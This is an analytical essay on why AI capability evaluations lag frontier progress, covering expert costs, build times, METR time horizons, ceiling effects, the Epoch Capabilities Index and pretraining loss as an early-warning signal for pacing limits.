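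Esposito and Zhang then assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people can write it. The rising cost of replacing items follows directly from that assumption, so the model can't be evidence that replacement costs rise. Whether cost accelerates also depends on how difficulty is measured. At a constant wage, the cost of a baseline rises in a straight line with hours of human work, but along a steep curve if difficulty is measured in doublings of those hours. The straight line is enough to justify pessimism, because the cost of a baseline at the frontier would grow tenfold a year for as long as the frontier horizon does.

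The data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluate AI systems. Its records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earn 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium is close to zero for routine tasks and 35% to 50% for the quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials. Among people with similar credentials and experience, those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earn a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest.

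A specialist who normally earns $100 an hour might get $135 to $150 for the hardest work. This premium is small compared with the growth in hours. A 50% rise in pay adds as much to the price of a frontier-length baseline as about two months of progress at the current rate. Even very rare expertise may not cost much more per hour, judging by FrontierMath's Tier 4. At the Berkeley weekend, mathematicians produced one usable problem for every six person-days. At eight hours a day, the $7,500 fee per problem comes to about $156 an hour, or less if one counts their preparation at home.

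These figures may understate the scarcity. The people best able to write a problem that defeats the strongest model may not be on the platform at any price, and some mathematicians presumably came to Berkeley for reasons other than the fee. The data also cover only one period, so they can't show whether the premium rises as models improve. Esposito and Zhang list the companion paper containing the detailed analysis as still in preparation, and micro1 has a commercial interest in portraying good experts as scarce.

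The same platform hires for both training and evaluation, so anyone who wants a doctor to write test items is probably bidding against AI developers who want that doctor to produce training data. Esposito and Zhang don't separate the two kinds of work, so it is unclear how much demand for training data has raised the price of evaluations.

### What more people can do

Builders can try to save calendar time by doing more of the work in parallel. Adamczewski thinks two more engineers would have helped MirrorCode a lot with adding programs and setting up the infrastructure. He is less sure that a 20-person team would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100. Open Problems also divides up the engineering, since contributors write their own verifiers, but Burnham's reviews still limit the pace.

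In another invented example, a build takes 26 weeks, with 12 spent on writing, eight on review by one lead expert, and six on design and the final run. The stages happen one after another. The last column uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Change | Lead time | Growth in the frontier horizon during the build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 weeks | 3.2 times |
| Three times as many writers | 18 weeks | 2.2 times |
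| AI doubles the speed of writing and review | 16 weeks | 2.0 times |
| Both | 12 weeks | 1.7 times |

Tripling the number of writers saves eight weeks, but adding even more couldn't bring the lead time below 14 weeks while one person reviews everything. Adding reviewers would help, though reviewers often disagree, as OpenAI's did over SWE-bench. Less careful review would also save time, but it let many errors into Humanity's Last Exam.

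### Small trial releases

Burnham's main answer to long lead times is to build smaller evaluations faster. A builder should publish a few items from the harder end of the planned range and see whether models solve them while writing the rest. If they do, the builder can move on to another project, having lost little. Adamczewski thinks the habit of working in private for months comes from academia, where researchers wait until they have a polished paper. He would prefer builders to work more like open-source developers, who release software early and keep improving it.

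The first trial can be as simple as giving one task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Burnham says that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do something useful and it still fails, that task can be the basis for a benchmark. He sees some risk in a project that needs six months of infrastructure work before it has a sample, but he isn't very worried, because he thinks any benchmark should start with a manual experiment like this.

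Epoch AI followed this advice with the pilot of Open Problems and the preliminary MirrorCode results. Trials are useful partly because builders are bad at guessing how hard their own tasks are. Adamczewski first underestimated how well models would do on MirrorCode, and may later have overestimated them. By the time of the podcast, his best guess was that models could rebuild any program of up to about 100,000 lines if given enough tokens. But when the full version of MirrorCode came out, no model had rebuilt a large program.

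A small sample can mislead, though. A model that fails all ten trial items might still solve as many as 26% of similar ones (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If it fails all of 30 items, that limit falls to about 10%.

A trial also doesn't show how hard the items will be when the evaluation is finished. Suppose the full set takes another six months, during which the frontier horizon grows 3.2-fold. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 10% score on the trial items would rise to 26% by release, and a 25% score would rise to 51%. A builder who wants a year of use after release should probably start with items that current models almost never solve. METR tries to do roughly this, mostly building tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years (METR 2026). At the current pace, frontier horizons grow between tenfold and a hundredfold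 in that time.

Trials can also reveal kinds of work at which models are unexpectedly weak. METR found that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models interpret images poorly. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on visual tasks. At the same hourly rate, a human baseline on a visual task would cost at most a fortieth as much as on a software task equally difficult for the model. One reader of the METR researcher's post suggested testing agents on the achievements in randomly chosen video games, which the games record automatically. Ideas like these support Burnham's faith in human cleverness, though a weakness in vision may disappear with the next model.

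### What AI speeds up

Esposito and Zhang's model counts only human effort as an input, so it can't show how far AI might relieve the shortage of experts. Adamczewski says AI tools are essential to most of his technical work. When pressed for a number, he guessed that they double his speed, but noted that people are bad at estimating this. Some of the mathematicians used AI to write their verifiers, and Burnham thinks it sped them up moderately. It helped much less with finding the problems.

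METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a measurement to compare with these guesses. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model to the next, whereas Adamczewski was comparing AI with no AI, so his guess of 2 may well be too low for this sort of work. But the pilot covered a single task with an obvious number to improve, which makes it somewhat like building a verifier but unlike choosing what to measure. METR also counted only active human time, so the calendar time saved may differ.

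METR's second suite also tests whether models can design evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard METR would need to use a design. In that case, models have improved a lot in a year but still can't design evaluations that METR would use. In its June tests, METR had noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

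AI has been far more useful for checking items that people wrote, as the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro showed. At frontier difficulty, though, this help tends to come late, because a model's disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence of an error until models can solve most of the items. Models can help earlier with checks that don't require solving the item. For example, a model that couldn't write the code can still detect that a test requires something missing from the instructions.

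AI can't speed up human baselines, because they measure how long a task takes people without AI. Baselining is the longest stage of building a time-horizon suite, and it won't get faster as models improve unless the builder estimates task times instead of measuring them.

### Can AI help keep pace with difficulty?

In METR's pilot, the speedup people got from AI on one optimisation task grew 1.8-fold between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which came out about four months apart. The frontier horizon grows about 2.2-fold in that time. If both rates held for a year, difficulty would grow tenfold and the speedup nearly sixfold, so the human time needed for each item would rise by about 70% instead of tenfold. This rough estimate covers only the parts of the work that AI does speed up, and it assumes that the gain in speedup carries over to building evaluations and continues for several more generations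 of models. METR's design test suggests that it doesn't yet carry over to the first step.

AI also speeds up the companies whose models the evaluations have to measure. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

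If AI doubles the speed of both evaluation building and frontier progress, the builder only partly keeps up. Suppose an evaluation used to take six months to build while the frontier horizon doubled every 7.2 months, and now it takes three months while the horizon doubles every 3.6. The horizon still grows 1.8-fold during the build, so the evaluation is no further behind at release. But the horizon now grows tenfold during a year of use, up from 3.2-fold, so the evaluation would last about half as long. To measure the frontier continuously, the builder would have to release new evaluations twice as often, and each would be as hard to design as the last.

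## What the delay does to detecting capability growth as it happens

Models keep improving while evaluators build new tasks to replace those that have become too easy. Anyone tracking this improvement month by month has to rely on old tasks where scores are already near the maximum, compare results from different sets of tasks, or wait for results on the new tasks, by which time the developer may already have a better model.

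### Scores near the ceiling

METR's confidence intervals show how a suite loses precision at the top of its difficulty range. The last column of the table converts each interval's width into months of progress, using the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's second suite.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top divided by bottom | Progress covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 | 5 months |
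| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 | 13 months |

The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 figures, which predate its March correction. The last row is the corrected estimate that Cotra gives. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour end of that interval is an extrapolation.

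Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. The interval was reportedly 8.5 to 55 hours. Its upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, a gap equal to nearly ten months of progress. Such a result is good evidence that a model can do half a day's work, but it doesn't rule out that the model can do a week's work.

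Near the ceiling, the estimate also depends on results from short tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks, and there are too few long tasks to constrain it.

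Errors in the recorded task lengths also matter more for the longest tasks. METR found that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true ones. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers in an exam tend to have had some luck. One analysis corrected for this and cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven and a half hours, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

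Percentage scores have a similar weakness. In the comments on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, readers discussed an attempt to convert Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified into a time horizon. The conversion implied a 5.7-fold jump over Claude Opus 4.6 in 61 days, or a doubling every 24 days. One reader objected that nobody knew the highest score the flawed tests allowed, so the conversion could give almost any answer.

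A rough calculation supports that reader's view. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model's horizon is proportional to its odds of success on tasks of a given length. Going from 80.9%, the top score in February 2026, to 93.9% then multiplies the horizon by 3.6 if the highest possible score is 100%, or by 15 if it is 95%.

### How long a change of pace takes to show

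If the frontier horizon had been doubling every seven months and began doubling every 3.6 months, it would move another 0.135 doublings above the old trend line each month. The lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 1.2 doublings below the estimate. With the same gap, it would take almost nine months for the whole interval to be above the old trend line. By then the horizon would have grown more than fivefold.

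A slowdown would be even harder to confirm. The upper end of the same interval is 2.5 doublings above the estimate, so if progress dropped back to the seven-month rate, it would take about 18 months for the whole interval to fall below the faster trend.

These figures compare one model with a trend and assume that analysts know the trend exactly. In practice, analysts have several models, and if METR has misjudged a task's length, the error affects all of them. The growth rate is therefore easier to establish than any single model's horizon, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found. But this advantage depends on keeping the tasks the same.

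### Replacing tasks changes the ruler

When METR moved from version 1 of its suite to version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time changed even though the models hadn't.

| Models included | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely tests how the new suite affects the early years, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the second row, growth appears about a quarter faster on the new tasks.

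Comparing two models shows where the extra speed came from. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the first GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. On version 1, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 289, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On version 1.1, the horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days. About four fifths of the change comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, a model almost three years old.

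METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without rigid selection criteria. It also changed the software in which models attempt the tasks. On the old tasks, that change alone cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though on the new suite the difference was only a minute. METR considers version 1.1 the better suite, so the shorter doubling time may well be more accurate. But a reader who saw only the two published figures might have concluded that progress had just sped up.

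A change of tasks can hide acceleration just as easily, even when few tasks change. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months apart, with horizons of about five and 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at about five hours, the implied doubling time is nearly five months.

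Most of that difference comes from the public machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the new model is simply good at optimisation problems. A suite with fewer such problems would have shown ordinary progress that February.

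Corrections to the analysis also change the estimated trend. If METR's March correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20% in the two-model example, the doubling time would lengthen from 151 days to 159.

Running the same models on both the old and new tasks is the best way to separate a change in the models from a change in the suite. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on version 1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed substantial changes to the software. A gap in the record therefore becomes harder to fill the longer the replacement suite takes to build.

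### When the scores arrive

Even when an evaluation suite is finished, a model's scores may come out long after its release. The table combines the update log on METR's results page with release dates from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Released | Added to METR's page | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
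| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

METR's tests take at least one to two weeks, so METR must have started testing o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release. Early access can remove this part of the delay. Without early access, a delay of 77 days is long enough for the frontier time horizon to grow 1.6-fold at the current rate.

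Developers also have unreleased models. Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many evaluations into one number. The strongest model it had released by early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. But it already had an internal model that scored 181.8 in September and one that scored 186.3 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Someone who tested only public models in early December would therefore have started at least two months behind.

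The next table adds up the delays, assuming the developer has a model for two months before releasing it, testing takes two weeks and a new suite takes six months to build.

| Situation | Total delay | Growth in the frontier horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tester has early access and a working suite | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Tester waits for release | 2.5 months | 1.6 times |
| Tester waits for release, then builds a new suite | 8.5 months | 5.1 times |

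The last row is a pessimistic case, because sensible builders start a new suite before the old one fails. Even so, METR's second suite came 28 weeks after its warning about the first. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier time horizon grew about 3.5-fold over those weeks.

### Paying to measure a new ability

Every new model needs its own runs, so computing costs keep adding up after an evaluation is built. A suite of 50 very long software tasks, each run six times, would need 300 runs per model. If each run cost $251, MirrorCode's figure for gotree, testing one model would cost about $75,000. At $2,600 per run, the amount Epoch AI spent on one large program, it would cost $780,000. Anthropic released at least four strong models between June and November 2026, and testing four would have cost between about $300,000 and $3.1 million.

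Ben Cottier of Epoch AI argues that a capability is most expensive to measure when it first appears but soon becomes cheap to use. On the Erdős problems, for example, nearly all of what Epoch AI spent on GPT-6 Astra went on failed attempts. A user who already knows which problem the model can solve doesn't have to pay to find it.

A limited testing budget can hide a new ability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task for $2,600, but the tester stops every run at $500 and records a failure. If we assume, for illustration, that the price falls tenfold in a year, the tester will first see a success after almost nine months. By the end of the year, anyone with $260 could get the same task done.

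### When the tests can't rule out a danger

Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which sets how strong the model's safeguards must be. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, it had to argue that the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. The tests Anthropic used to make this argument were no longer difficult enough for the model, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

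Staff who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that short, tidy tests miss, so their opinion is useful evidence. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if all of them had agreed, as many as 17% of similar staff could have disagreed (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Colleagues also talk to one another and use the model for similar work, so they might share the same mistake, and surveying more of them might not correct it.

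Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision in *Claude Opus 4.6* but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down. He didn't expect it to reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

Outsiders struggle to check such decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of AI that automates research. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the argument relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's own research evaluations and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Public tests with enough headroom would have let others check at least part of the argument.

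For later models, Anthropic added a measure of the overall pace of progress. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index in the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. When Claude Opus 4.7 followed, Anthropic drew a straight line through the scores of eight earlier leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above it, which Anthropic considered within normal error. This method tests whether progress has sped up, rather than whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

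### Joining many evaluations on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 evaluations, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which turns the S-curve into a formula:

Expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

σ is the logistic function, as in METR's curve. C is the model's capability, D is the evaluation's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

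The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided other models' scores link the tests. Suppose a is 1 for two evaluations, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that evaluation's difficulty. A middle model scores 88% on the easy evaluation, so its capability is two units higher than the old model's. It scores 12% on the hard evaluation, so that evaluation's difficulty is two units above the middle model's capability. If a new model scores 50% on the hard evaluation, its capability is four units above the old model's.

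Joining evaluations in this way also improves precision. In data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index with a score of 154.0 and an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier took under 14 months to climb the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and at that rate the interval covers between four and five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.6's interval on METR's suite covers 13 months. But the index's intervals for the leading models extended further above their scores than below, as METR's do near the ceiling of its suite. GPT-5.2's interval ran from three points below its score to five above.

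If the pace on Anthropic's trend line doubled, a model would gain about 1.1 extra points a month. With intervals like those of the leading models, a model would stand out clearly from the old line after two to three months, compared with nine months in the METR example, though individual releases also scatter around any trend.

### Did progress accelerate?

Epoch AI has looked for acceleration in several measures and found it well after it began. In one analysis, using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score on the index had started rising 90% faster in April 2024, 20 months earlier. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI links both to reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first of these, o1-preview, until September 2024, so a date fitted to a trend can evidently be off by months.

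Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more carefully in April by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This penalises a curve that follows past scores closely but forecasts badly.

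Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test couldn't establish the exact growth rate or whether the acceleration would continue.

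The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 set of machine-learning problems, showed steady progress. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in recent training. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can most easily train models. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

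Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A ten-point rise from 120 may not be the same improvement as a ten-point rise from 170. If the same improvement adds more points higher on the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. Agreement between three measures helps only if they aren't all distorted in the same way.

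### Why joining can't replace hard items

An index can tell strong models apart only if they fail some items. In the formula with a equal to 1, a model that scores 98% is 3.9 units above the evaluation's difficulty and one that scores 99% is 4.6 units above it, a difference of one answer on a 100-item evaluation. A model that scores 100% could be five units above or 50, because any large enough value of C fits. If it also scores 100% on the other 36 evaluations, the index still has no upper limit for it, and any finite score would come from the statistician's assumptions.

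To detect capability growth as it happens, someone still has to build at least one hard evaluation that the model partly fails, because adding more easy ones doesn't help. Epoch AI says the main obstacle in its acceleration study was finding evaluations that covered a wide enough range of models.

The index also can't measure abilities that its evaluations leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. A high index score therefore didn't show that a model still had room to improve on those tasks.

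### Pretraining loss as an early signal

Pretraining loss measures progress without expert-written items. It is the error a model makes, after the first stage of training, when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers can measure it before they teach the model to use tools or solve problems, so it is available earlier than any agent evaluation. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

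On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of his company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

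First, loss does not measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone watching only the loss would have missed the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

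Loss can also exaggerate a change in the pace of progress. METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. The index may have missed some of the improvement because its evaluations were too easy, or a given fall in loss may now add less to what models can do. Harder evaluations would help distinguish between these explanations.

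Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look worse on the index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. A limit on loss alone would also push developers towards more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

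He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with the index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test models before release. Anthropic has also raised the idea of a pause of some days between finishing a new internal model and using it for AI research, to leave time for evaluation. METR's time-horizon tests would probably need longer than that, even with a finished suite.
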